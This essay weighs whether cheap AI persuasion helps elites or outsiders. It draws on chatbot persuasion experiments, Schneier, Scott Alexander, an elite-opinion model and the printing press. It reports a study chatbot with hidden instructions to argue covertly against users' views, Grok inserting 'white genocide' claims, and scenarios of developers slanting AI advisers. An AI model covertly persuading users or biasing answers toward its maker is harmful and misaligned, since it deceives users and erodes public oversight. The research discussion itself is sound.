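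The chatbots also took more of people's time. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, which most people need over two minutes to read, while the video lasted a minute at most. The video was probably more persuasive per minute. This matters to a campaign because a voter who sits through an advertisement may not be willing to chat.

The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models and did not include an advertisement for comparison. The models' average effects ranged from 11.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

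Chen and colleagues found less support for the idea that information is what persuades people. Telling some of the chatbots to rely on facts and evidence made no clear difference overall. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but OpenAI's models did worse. GPT-5's effect was 11 points with the instruction and 20.4 without it. Conversations that put more emphasis on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The two teams measured different things, since a chatbot can make many claims without citing sources. Their findings don't necessarily contradict each other, but it isn't yet clear why AI is persuasive.

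Until somebody works this out, good instructions will have to come from testing. An instruction that makes one model more persuasive can make another much less so, and discovering this took thousands of participants. A party that already pays pollsters can run such tests on each new model, but a tenants' association can only read the published results, which may be about models that nobody uses any more.

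### What elites gain when AI beats their staff

If AI only matched professional communicators, elites who already employed them would save some money but be no more persuasive than before. If AI is better, elites can replace their communicators or add to them and become more persuasive, so they can gain from AI even though they already had staff. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that powerful organisations could use AI in place of the professionals they employ for text-based campaigns, but point out that small charities and activists could also use it to compete with better-funded rivals.

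Elites were also never as well supplied with communicators as the argument suggests. They had plenty of speeches and press releases, but even the richest campaigns haven't had enough skilled people to talk with every voter for ten minutes. This shortage limits even effective methods, such as the door-to-door canvassing in New Haven. AI may therefore add most to what elites already had by holding live conversations, if voters are willing to talk to it.

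Suppose, in the invented budget, that AI messages are 1.5 times as persuasive as professional ones, about the ratio between the chatbots and the immigration video. If both groups used professionals before, both improve by the same factor. The ratio between the groups stays at about 51:1, but the gap grows from $10.8 million to about $16.2 million, measured at the old price of professional campaigning.

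Now suppose the fringe group's old material was only half as persuasive as the elite group's. The fringe group would have started 200:1 behind and would still end up 51:1 behind, so the gap would narrow much more. But in both cases the elite group, which had professional staff from the beginning, now gets the equivalent of a $16.5 million campaign for $10 million.

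## The case that cheap persuasion favours those who already hold power

Elites who already employed professional persuaders can still gain from AI, and several writers expect them to gain more than anyone else. Bruce Schneier gave one reason in 2013, writing about the internet.

### The quick and the strong

Early enthusiasts expected the internet to undermine governments, political parties and large companies. In *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, Schneier (2013) accepted that some of this had happened but thought that the traditional powers were now winning. Schneier argued that technology magnifies power, but that some groups adopt it sooner than others. Dissidents, criminals and other marginal groups move first because they have no bureaucracy to slow them down and some of them ignore the law. Large institutions take longer but have more power to magnify. In Syria, for example, dissidents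 organised on Facebook, and the government used it to work out whom to arrest.

Suppose a government starts with 100 units of influence and a dissident group with 1, and a new technology triples the influence of anyone who uses it. While only the dissidents have it, the government's lead falls from 100:1 to about 33:1. Once the government has it too, the lead returns to 100:1, and the absolute gap has grown from 99 units to 297. Schneier thought institutions also got more out of the technology, which would leave the dissidents worse off in relative terms than at the start. If it quadruples the government's influence and only triples the dissidents', the lead grows to about 133:1.

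This arithmetic may understate what outsiders gain, because tripling doesn't account for groups that couldn't have existed before. Schneier also pointed out that the internet let scattered groups coordinate for the first time, while it only gave institutions more of what they already had.

The theory therefore predicts that outsiders will gain early and institutions will recover later, but it doesn't predict the eventual balance between them. Schneier (2017), in *The Quick vs the Strong*, judged that trends favoured the strong, because a few companies controlled more and more of the internet. But Schneier expected the pattern to be cyclical, and thought newer technologies could favour the quick again within twenty years.

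How much outsiders gain in the meantime depends on how long their head start lasts. Police took about a decade to catch up with online crime, according to *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, and Schneier expected such delays to grow as technology changed faster. The delay doesn't seem to have grown with AI writing. Liang and colleagues found that large institutions were using it in their press releases within two years of ChatGPT's release. Institutions probably adopted it quickly because employees can start using a chatbot without new equipment or much training. They may be slower to let AI hold live conversations with voters, since somebody has to answer for what it says.

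Most people are neither quick to exploit new technology nor powerful. Schneier compared them to peasants under feudal lords, because they lack the technical skill to evade large institutions and don't belong to any group that resists those institutions. Chatbots have removed the need for writing skill, but running a thousand fake accounts without getting caught still takes technical skill. Any early advantage for outsiders could therefore go mostly to criminals and well-organised dissidents, and little of it to groups such as tenants' associations.

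*Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes opposing sides' use of the same tools as an arms race, and expects any advantage to be temporary, except for the companies that sell AI to everyone involved. In the 2017 dispute over net neutrality, both sides used simple software to send the government millions of comments. AI can now make such comments specific and relevant, so officials can't dismiss them as easily, and agencies turn to AI to read them.

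These companies are elites too, but revenue isn't influence over public opinion. A company can sell millions of subscriptions without changing anyone's views on tax. It could turn the money into influence by lobbying, or by shaping its models' answers.

### Philosophy Bear's worry and Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Philosophy Bear warned that the wealthy would control the most bots, because running language models takes expensive chips, and that this would erode what democracy the internet has. Websites could charge fees to keep bots out, but that would also favour people with money. Philosophy Bear advised readers to log off and build connections and organisations in real life.

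Another blogger, Scott Alexander, replied in 2023 that most of this would happen to a very limited degree or not at all. He distinguished two scenarios. In the milder one, chatbots pose as friendly strangers in people's social media replies and patiently answer every objection to, say, an argument against vaccines. In the worse one, half of a person's online friends are secretly bots, which keep up the friendship for months or years and occasionally slip in a persuasive anecdote, such as one about a grandmother who died right after her vaccination.

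Alexander first argued that bots flooding the world with false arguments would change little, because arguments were never scarce. The writer Alex Berenson had already published years of skilful articles against Covid vaccines, and most people had read one or two of them at most. What people see depends on what the media choose to cover and on their own habits, so a million more writers like him would make little difference. Human writers also already tailored arguments to liberals, parents and the elderly, so more versions from bots would add little.

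Bots that pose as friends don't need readers to come to them, so Alexander gave other reasons for doubting that they would matter much:

- **Social filters.** Well-known people already deal with crowds of strangers who feign friendship to win support for something, and they mostly ignore them. Other people gather in small online communities where members know each other.
- **Technical filters.** Websites could demand proof of identity or a payment for each account. Alexander worried more that companies and governments would use bots as an excuse to take away people's privacy.
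- **Backlash.** Someone who discovers that a friend of a year's standing was a bot advertising Pepsi may never buy Pepsi again.
- **Competition among bots.** Most bots would promote cryptocurrency scams, as spam bots already did, because people seldom change their minds on big political questions. These bots would take up most of the room that people have for online friends.

News stories usually imagined propaganda bots spreading Covid disinformation, which governments, social media companies and AI developers were all keen to suppress. Alexander argued in the reply that, in a race to use such bots, a side with ten times as many people and a hundred times as much institutional support should win. Commercial chatbots already repeated mainstream liberal views, he wrote, and would be many versions ahead before anyone had a good disinformation bot. So the larger danger might be that bots entrench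 establishment views and drown out dissent. Alexander suggested that anyone unconcerned about this in America should at least worry about it in China.

Some researchers doubt that AI favours governments in this way. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) dispute the common assumption that autocracies gain more from AI than open societies do, in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, published in the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein argues that activists are learning to use AI against repressive governments.

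Alexander's only figures on bots came from a count of tweets about climate change, in which 83.1% of the bots' tweets supported activism and 16.9% were sceptical. This fits the prediction, but if human users were divided in about the same way, the bots didn't change the balance of the debate.

There is also reason to expect the less popular side to use bots more, because a few thousand fake supporters add little to a movement of millions but can make a movement of two hundred look like a real force. Backlash should also deter respectable organisations more than others, since they have a reputation to lose. It did not deter the operators of one Russia-linked network. According to *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, the network used 968 X accounts to impersonate Americans, and the US Justice Department said it disrupted the network in 2024. Alexander foresaw this objection but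 did not trust the establishment to hold back, citing a single small donation through a Democratic fundraising site that had led to years of unwanted text messages.

### Which of Alexander's assumptions still hold

Alexander expected Berenson to keep writing better arguments than chatbots for many years. That expectation has proved wrong, at least for typed conversation, where Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. This barely weakens the point about supply, because an argument's quality doesn't affect people who never see it.

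Dissenters don't have to wait for a usable bot either. Anyone with some technical skill can now download a capable model and train it to stop refusing requests. These open models are some months behind the best commercial ones, but the gap matters little. The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 already changed more minds than a professional advocacy video did, and open models have had more than a year to catch up with them.

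Commercial chatbots do not all share one political outlook. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that xAI's Grok was an overt attempt to make an AI system follow a political agenda.

A few companies still run the best models and decide what those models will refuse to do. A group that these companies dislike has to use a slightly worse model. Large organisations can also afford to run more copies of a model, as Philosophy Bear feared, although running one has become much cheaper.

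Alexander also treated the establishment's opinions as fixed. He named Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as a source of anti-vaccine material, but Kennedy became US health secretary in 2025. The side with the most institutional support may well win a race to use propaganda bots, but an election can change which side that is. So the argument is a better guide to who will have influence than to which opinions will spread.

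### A model of elites that can buy opinion

Kunievsky models what elites would do with public opinion if they did win the race. The simplest version has one elite, two possible policies and two periods. At the start of each period, events determine which policy the elite wants. It can enact that policy only if at least half the public supports it, but it can first pay to change the level of support. The cost is convex, meaning each extra point of support costs more than the one before.

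Suppose getting the preferred policy is worth 1, and moving support from p to p′ costs k(p′ − p)². Better persuasion technology lowers k.

| Change in support | Cost at k = 100 | Cost at k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 points | 1 | 0.25 |
| 20 points | 4 | 1 |

In the last period the elite has no future to consider. It will pay up to 1 for a majority, and it stops at 50% because further support costs money and brings no benefit. It therefore acts only if support is already at least 0.5 − 1/√k, which is 40% at k = 100 and 30% at k = 25.

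Opposition from just over 60% of the public used to be enough to stop a policy. Now it takes just over 70%. At k = 4, the elite can afford to win support for a policy that nobody backs at first, so public opinion no longer restrains it.

In the first period, the elite doesn't yet know which policy it will want next, so it can gain by reducing support for the policy it wants now. Suppose 60% of people support that policy. The elite already has its majority, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite policy in the next period and have to shift opinion by 10 percentage points. If it cares equally about both periods, it does best to reduce support to about 57% now. At k = 25, this costs about 0.03 and lowers the expected cost of the next campaign from 0.125 to about 0.056, so the expected total falls from 0.125 to about 0.083.

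A nearly even split works like insurance for the elite, because it can tip opinion either way at little cost. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, however many periods there are, and that cheaper persuasion brings opinion to an even split faster. The elite is also more willing to campaign when another period follows, because a campaign now also helps it later. In the two-period example, it would campaign in the first period with support as low as about 38% at k = 100 and 26% at k = 25.

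Kunievsky calls this effect a "polarization pull", using polarisation to mean only that the public is close to evenly divided on one question. By this definition, neighbours who are evenly split over a bus lane are fully polarised, even if they disagree amicably.

### Two elites that take turns

Most democracies have rival elites, so Kunievsky adds a second elite to the model, which always wants the opposite policy. The two take turns in power and face the same costs, and only the one in power can move opinion. An even split is risky for the elite that creates it, because the rival can tip it just as cheaply. The elite in power may do better to push support to a level that is just too expensive for the rival to overturn. Kunievsky calls these levels "semi-lock" positions. They are 40% and 60% at k = 100, and 30% and 70% at k = 25.

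Suppose a policy has 55% support, the elite in power wants it, and the rival takes over in the next period. At k = 100, the elite in power can raise support to 60% at a cost of 0.25, and the rival will then leave the policy alone. The first elite has an even chance of still wanting the policy by then, so preserving it is worth 0.5 to that elite on average, more than the cost.

At k = 25 the elite would have to raise support to 70%, which costs about 0.56. The lock is still worth only 0.5, so the elite leaves opinion where it is, and the rival gets its way in the next period.

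Cheaper persuasion can therefore make it harder for an elite to protect its policies from a rival. When k is below 4, no majority is large enough to be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, expensive persuasion can leave opinion fixed, while cheap persuasion moves it towards an even split. Both elites then get the policies they want while they are in power, so the public no longer constrains them, but each can still lose its policies to the other.

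However, Kunievsky's model assumes that only elites have the technology, so it can't show whether wider access to AI would weaken them, as the levelling argument claims. If a fringe movement could also move opinion at k = 25, a nearly even split would be as risky for a single elite as it is for two rivals, and the elite might have to spend heavily just to keep its majority. The model explains what elites would do with an advantage in persuasion, but it doesn't show that they will have one.

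Two other assumptions may make elites look stronger than they are: the public never votes anyone out, because elites take turns in power, and opinion stays where an elite puts it until someone pays to move it again. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, most of AI's effect on opinion disappeared within five to ten months. If opinion drifts back like this, an elite has less reason to pay now for a split in opinion that will be useful next year, although it could still pay for a majority in a vote next week.

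### Hadshar on AI advisers

While the elites in Kunievsky's account have to run campaigns, Hadshar is more concerned that elites could control the AI systems people use to find out what is going on. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar argues that a handful of people could gradually end up making all the important decisions without a coup. One cause would be "epistemic interference", which erodes most people's ability to understand events and act together in their own interests.

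Hadshar expects AI to speed up change so much that people can't keep up without an AI adviser to select and explain the news. Developers may bias these advisers in the company's favour, deliberately or through carelessness. The developers and their governments also have the best models, the most data and the most computing power, so they understand events better than everyone else. They could use this advantage to hide what they are doing, or to run a separate persuasion campaign for each member of Congress, including help with re-election. The public would then struggle to notice that it was losing power, let alone organise against it.

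In an imaginary scenario set in the early 2030s, an American president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. Citizens ask their AI advisers about it. Most of the advisers run on models made by one of the two companies. They argue convincingly that the merger is good for the country, and the president's proposal fails with little fuss.

The companies' power in this scenario comes largely from deciding what people hear about and which explanation they hear first, so they don't have to talk anyone out of a firm opinion. This is closer to agenda-setting than to the persuasion researchers measure in experiments with debaters. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that elections might continue, with voters choosing whoever offers the best state handouts, while a small group settles foreign policy and investment.

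The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that most people still get their news from mainstream sources they trust, and distrust AI. Few users would expect ChatGPT to be impartial about OpenAI, the company that makes it. Hadshar replied that people also learned to believe much of what they read on the internet, and that they will need AI to cope with the amount of information. The danger is a bias too slight to notice, because people would stop using an AI adviser that was flagrantly biased. Hadshar also thinks journalists and judges, whose job is to check the powerful and who might come to rely on the same advisers, may matter more than the public as a whole.

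The argument depends on AI becoming much more capable. Hadshar would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving, though some companies would still have a lot of influence. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the article, Hadshar also reports finding "surprisingly little analysis" of how epistemic interference would happen in practice. 80,000 Hours accepts that such interference probably wouldn't concentrate power to an extreme degree by itself.

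Hadshar's own article contains the best reply. AI may never become much more persuasive than people are, and perhaps no developer will keep a large lead over the others. If competition continues, ordinary people will also have access to good models and can use them to check what powerful people tell them.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* reports that field experiments on online manipulation still find small changes in attitudes or none. But AI is already more persuasive than human experts in a single typed conversation, so the limit on its persuasiveness there can't be very low. The effect of one conversation mostly fades, but an AI adviser that someone consults every morning could renew it each time.

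Competition is the more convincing part of the reply. Someone who suspects a chatbot of protecting its developer can ask a rival company's chatbot, since the rival has no reason to protect that developer. This should work well when the companies' interests conflict, for example over whose model is safer. It works less well when they all want the same answer, for example on whether governments should regulate AI more strictly.

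## The case that attention and trust, not persuasive skill, limit influence

The media researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay and the blogger Karthik Tadepalli doubt that whoever has better persuasion tools will change more minds. They think attempts at persuasion mostly fail because the audience isn't paying attention or doesn't trust the speaker, and better writing solves neither problem. People who expect AI to help ordinary people and people who expect it to help elites both assume that better tools do change more minds. If Simon, Altay and Tadepalli are right, cheaper production won't shift influence to anyone.

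### Demand, trust and attention

In their Reuters Institute article, Simon and Altay argue that people who worry about AI misinformation focus on supply and neglect demand. People seek out claims that suit what they already believe. For example, people who dislike vaccines are much more likely than others to visit websites that criticise vaccines. Few people see much false or inflammatory material online, and those who do have usually gone looking for it. Those people already have plenty to read, as Scott Alexander also argued.

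Better-quality misleading content may not help much either. Someone who wants to mislead voters can take a real photograph out of context, or repeat a true story about one immigrant's crime until such crimes seem typical. These methods are enough for an audience that already likes the conclusion.

Simon and Altay also think the source of content matters more than its production quality. A poor smartphone video shared by the BBC has far more impact than an excellent video shared by an ordinary social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. Improving a video with AI doesn't give the user a reputation like the BBC's.

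This argument depends on people having sources they trust. Simon's larger worry, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, is that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and news organisations will erode trust in all of them. The BBC's advantage over an unknown account would then shrink, even if nobody trusted that account more than before.

Getting people's attention is the other obstacle. A canvasser, for example, has to start talking before the person at the door closes it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes experiments on AI as "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered to read long messages and treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

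Tadepalli's evidence includes OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, since nobody else was replying. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better replies wouldn't have helped much if nobody was reading them. Tadepalli also sees no sign of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm results, although too many things affect elections for the results to rule out a small effect.

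Simon and Altay allow for some exceptions. AI content could have more effect on topics that few other messages address, which might include a council's plan to close a library. They also expect cheap, polished content to help dishonest publishers more than honest ones, because dishonest publishers have less money to begin with and no reputation to protect. They still doubt that this will change many votes.

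### What the experiments found

The sceptics have to explain why AI is so persuasive in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, as in the later comparison with expert persuaders. They could leave after two exchanges and still get paid, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes, so at least in that setting, people were willing to keep talking about politics.

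The researchers measured how much different changes to the models added to their effect:

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 points |
| Newer instead of older post-training for GPT-4o | 3.50 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Personalising the argument | 0.43 points |

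The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction. The researchers' post-training methods raised a model's persuasive effect by as much as 51%. A version of Meta's open model Llama that is small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Choosing among drafts added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were less varied.

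So a small group doesn't need the largest model to be persuasive. But the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that AI companies can gain a lot from post-training that outsiders can't see or copy.

Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that political psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

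Personalisation never added more than one point, even when the model knew the participant's age, party, initial opinion and reasons for holding it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This removes one advantage that elites might have had from detailed voter data, which, as Simon and Altay point out, major parties can afford and small parties often can't.

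The more persuasive versions were usually less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. About 30% of that combination's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. False claims don't seem to have been the reason it worked, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

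Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes.

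The effects were larger in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that roughly one in ten participants in those countries changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. The effect also exceeded 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans may have moved less in the presidential race because they had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

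The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). This counts against Simon's prediction that people will discount what chatbots tell them, as they discount politicians they distrust. A better reply to the evidence of persuasion is that researchers arranged all of these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that people would sustain such demanding political discussions outside a survey.

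### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

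- A control group kept using the ordinary chatbot.
- A stealth group got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- An open-persuasion group used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

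The researchers chose basic income as the topic to give the stealth chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
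| Support for or against $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

On the participants' five-point scale, the stealth effect was about 0.05 points, compared with 0.49 for the open conversation. The 1-point shift on the monthly payment has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could easily be zero.

The stealth chatbot had few chances to persuade people. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the stealth group still never encountered the subject. Overall, the subject came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

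The chatbot's lack of chances to argue its side doesn't explain the whole difference. Because of the hidden instructions, the share of people who heard it argue its assigned side at least once rose by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from these additional people, it averaged 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations per person. That is still about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

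Much of the remaining difference probably arose because the chatbot said so little. To avoid suspicion, it mentioned basic income only in passing, using a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before it, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, though these people may have differed from the rest.

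The same models had a larger effect in a separate experiment, where a single conversation about basic income moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

Although the chatbot was restrained, the stealth group rated it as more biased than the control group did and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, and the two groups sent about as many messages. If a company made its chatbot argue more forcefully, users would be more likely to notice. In May 2025, for example, xAI's Grok conspicuously brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

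Other features of the test could make its result too high or too low. Basic income is an obscure issue in American politics, so Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a prominent election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and post-training could have made it more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

The test is weak evidence about new issues, such as a company merger announced yesterday, because participants could already have heard arguments about basic income. It also involved only one chatbot, and everything else they read and heard stayed the same. If every major chatbot had the same slant, and journalists who used them adopted it, people would hear the same argument from several sources.

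The stealth chatbot also usually had to introduce the subject itself, whereas Rose Hadshar worries about people who ask an AI adviser to explain an event and get a slanted answer. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view of social media and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the stealth effect, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. So slanting an answer may be much more effective than slipping an unrelated opinion into a conversation.

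### The price of an audience

In real life, campaigns have to pay to reach people. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included that expense when estimating the cost of persuading one voter with a video or a chatbot. In their first experiment, each raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later.

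Campaign staff told the researchers that a YouTube ad viewers can't skip had recently cost about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. People watch such ads less attentively at home than in a paid survey, so the researchers assumed that only 1% of the effect measured in the survey would remain. The ad would then raise support by 0.05 percentage points, so persuading one voter would take 2,000 views and cost $100.

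Nobody can make a voter talk to a chatbot before watching a video, so the researchers tried three ways of recruiting people:

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site with paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that every conversation has the full 5-point effect, so $3.68 becomes $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version gives a range of $48 to $75. A "persuaded voter" here is one more person who supports a policy, but that person may not vote differently as a result.

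Running the AI cost about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all the rest of the money was spent finding people to talk to it. With unpaid advertisements on Meta, a free chatbot would lower the cost per persuaded voter only from $74 to $73.

Suppose a campaign paid a person $5 to have the same conversation. The AI would do it for 5 cents, which is 99% less. But the campaign would still have to spend $3.63 on advertisements to find each voter, so the total per conversation would fall by only about 57%, from $8.63 to $3.68.

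It isn't clear that AI is cheaper than advertising. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the advertisement's measured effect would survive in the real world, then reduced it to the lowest answer, 1%, while leaving the chatbot's effect at 100%. The median answer was 14%, which would bring the cost of the advertisement down to about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot's effect was probably too high as well, since people recruited through Meta engaged with the chatbot less than those recruited through Prolific.

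Newer models shift the comparison back toward chatbots. In the later experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as an immigration video. If that advantage lasted, the chatbot's estimated cost range would fall to between $32 and $50. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to which method is cheaper, but they show that most of the cost of a chatbot campaign comes from finding an audience.

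It may also be hard to find enough people at any price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to half of American adults would persuade about 57,000 voters, but this estimate may be too high because the advertisement carried a university's name. Tadepalli mentions a 2026 campaign whose chatbots got replies from 1.7% of the voters they texted.

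At $50 per persuaded voter, a tenants' association with $1,000 could win over 20 people, while a company with $10 million could win over 200,000 if it could reach that many. When text becomes free to produce, the company's lead stays about the same.

### Close elections, willing users and apparent majorities

Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as the ones they found could matter in a close election. If half of 10 million voters use the same chatbot, and it gets 1% of them to switch from one candidate to the other, those 50,000 voters change the margin by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point. The 1% figure is probably too high for a contest between two well-known candidates, but plenty of elections are decided by less than one point.

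However, only someone who already reaches millions of people could use such a small effect. A fringe movement with an equally persuasive chatbot and 500 users would gain five votes. Small effects are therefore a good reason to worry about companies with popular chatbots, but they wouldn't help newcomers much.

The attention argument is also weaker when people start the conversation themselves, because nobody has to buy their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their comparison with expert persuaders that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, and that some of them discuss politics. If a chatbot became one of the few trusted sources that Simon and Altay say people rely on, that trust would also increase its influence.

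People may even be less guarded with a chatbot than with another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion with a language model, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They may have seen little point in arguing, since people in an earlier pilot study rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. The effect may not extend to politics, because Chen and colleagues' immigration chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human.

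Political conversations are still a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. About 5.75% touched on politics and social issues more broadly. Even 0.51% is a lot of conversations for a widely used chatbot, but the people who start them are probably more interested in politics and harder to persuade than most. The company that runs the chatbot would have the best chance to influence them.

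Fake accounts can influence people without winning an argument. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI is probably not yet better than professionals outside experiments, but defines persuasion broadly enough to include changing what people believe everyone else knows or accepts. Someone who ignores 500 posts from unknown accounts may still come away thinking that many people hold the view expressed in them, even if Tadepalli is right to doubt that such a post has ever changed anyone's mind. None of these experiments measured that kind of influence. It still requires an audience, because accounts that only reply to each other can't make a view look popular to anyone else.

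## Who gained from the printing press and from radio

The printing press and radio each made it much cheaper to reach an audience, and economists have measured some of the effects on religion and elections. Both technologies sometimes helped outsiders, but how much depended on who ran the presses and transmitters.

### The Church's presses and Luther's pamphlets

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. According to *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012), 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press by 1500. Printers had by then produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. The press, together with cheaper paper and ink, cut the price of books by about 85%.

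The Catholic Church was the first to gain from the printing press. It was one of the printers' biggest early customers, commissioning ordinances, indulgences (documents that promised relief from punishment for sins) and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. The Church had a head start of about sixty years over outsiders, although Schneier expected outsiders to gain early from a new technology and institutions to catch up later.

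In October 1517, Martin Luther, a professor in the small town of Wittenberg, began to circulate his complaints about the Church. Printers in several German cities reprinted them within months, and by 1520 his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. A typical Protestant pamphlet had about eight pages and was cheap, easy to hide and suitable for reading aloud to people who couldn't read.

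Most of the people who spread Luther's message were priests and scholars who already had a pulpit, and few were ordinary townspeople. Merchants and city councils, some of whose members wanted the Church's property, often helped them. When peasants across much of Germany rebelled in 1524, Luther rejected their grievances, although he urged the lords to settle peacefully.

### Towns with a press and towns without

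Rubin tested whether having a press made a town more likely to become Protestant. Printers tended to settle in large towns with bishops and universities, where the Church was strong, so Rubin adjusted for these differences. Without the adjustment, European towns that had a press by 1500 were less likely to convert than towns without one.

Rubin also used each town's distance from Mainz. Printing spread from there because Gutenberg's former assistants and partners knew how to cast metal type and kept the method secret. Towns near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press, for reasons that had no obvious connection with their religion.

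The table gives the estimated increase in a town's chance of being Protestant if it had a press by 1500:

| Method | By 1530 | By 1560 | By 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for differences between towns | no clear effect | 9.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Also using distance from Mainz | 52.1 points | 43.6 points | 28.7 points |

The larger estimates are right only if distance from Mainz affected a town's religion through printing alone. Rubin found that distance didn't predict whether a town had a bishop, governed itself or grew quickly. The estimates also account for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, the two early centres of reform. But news and travelling preachers could have followed the same roads as the printers.

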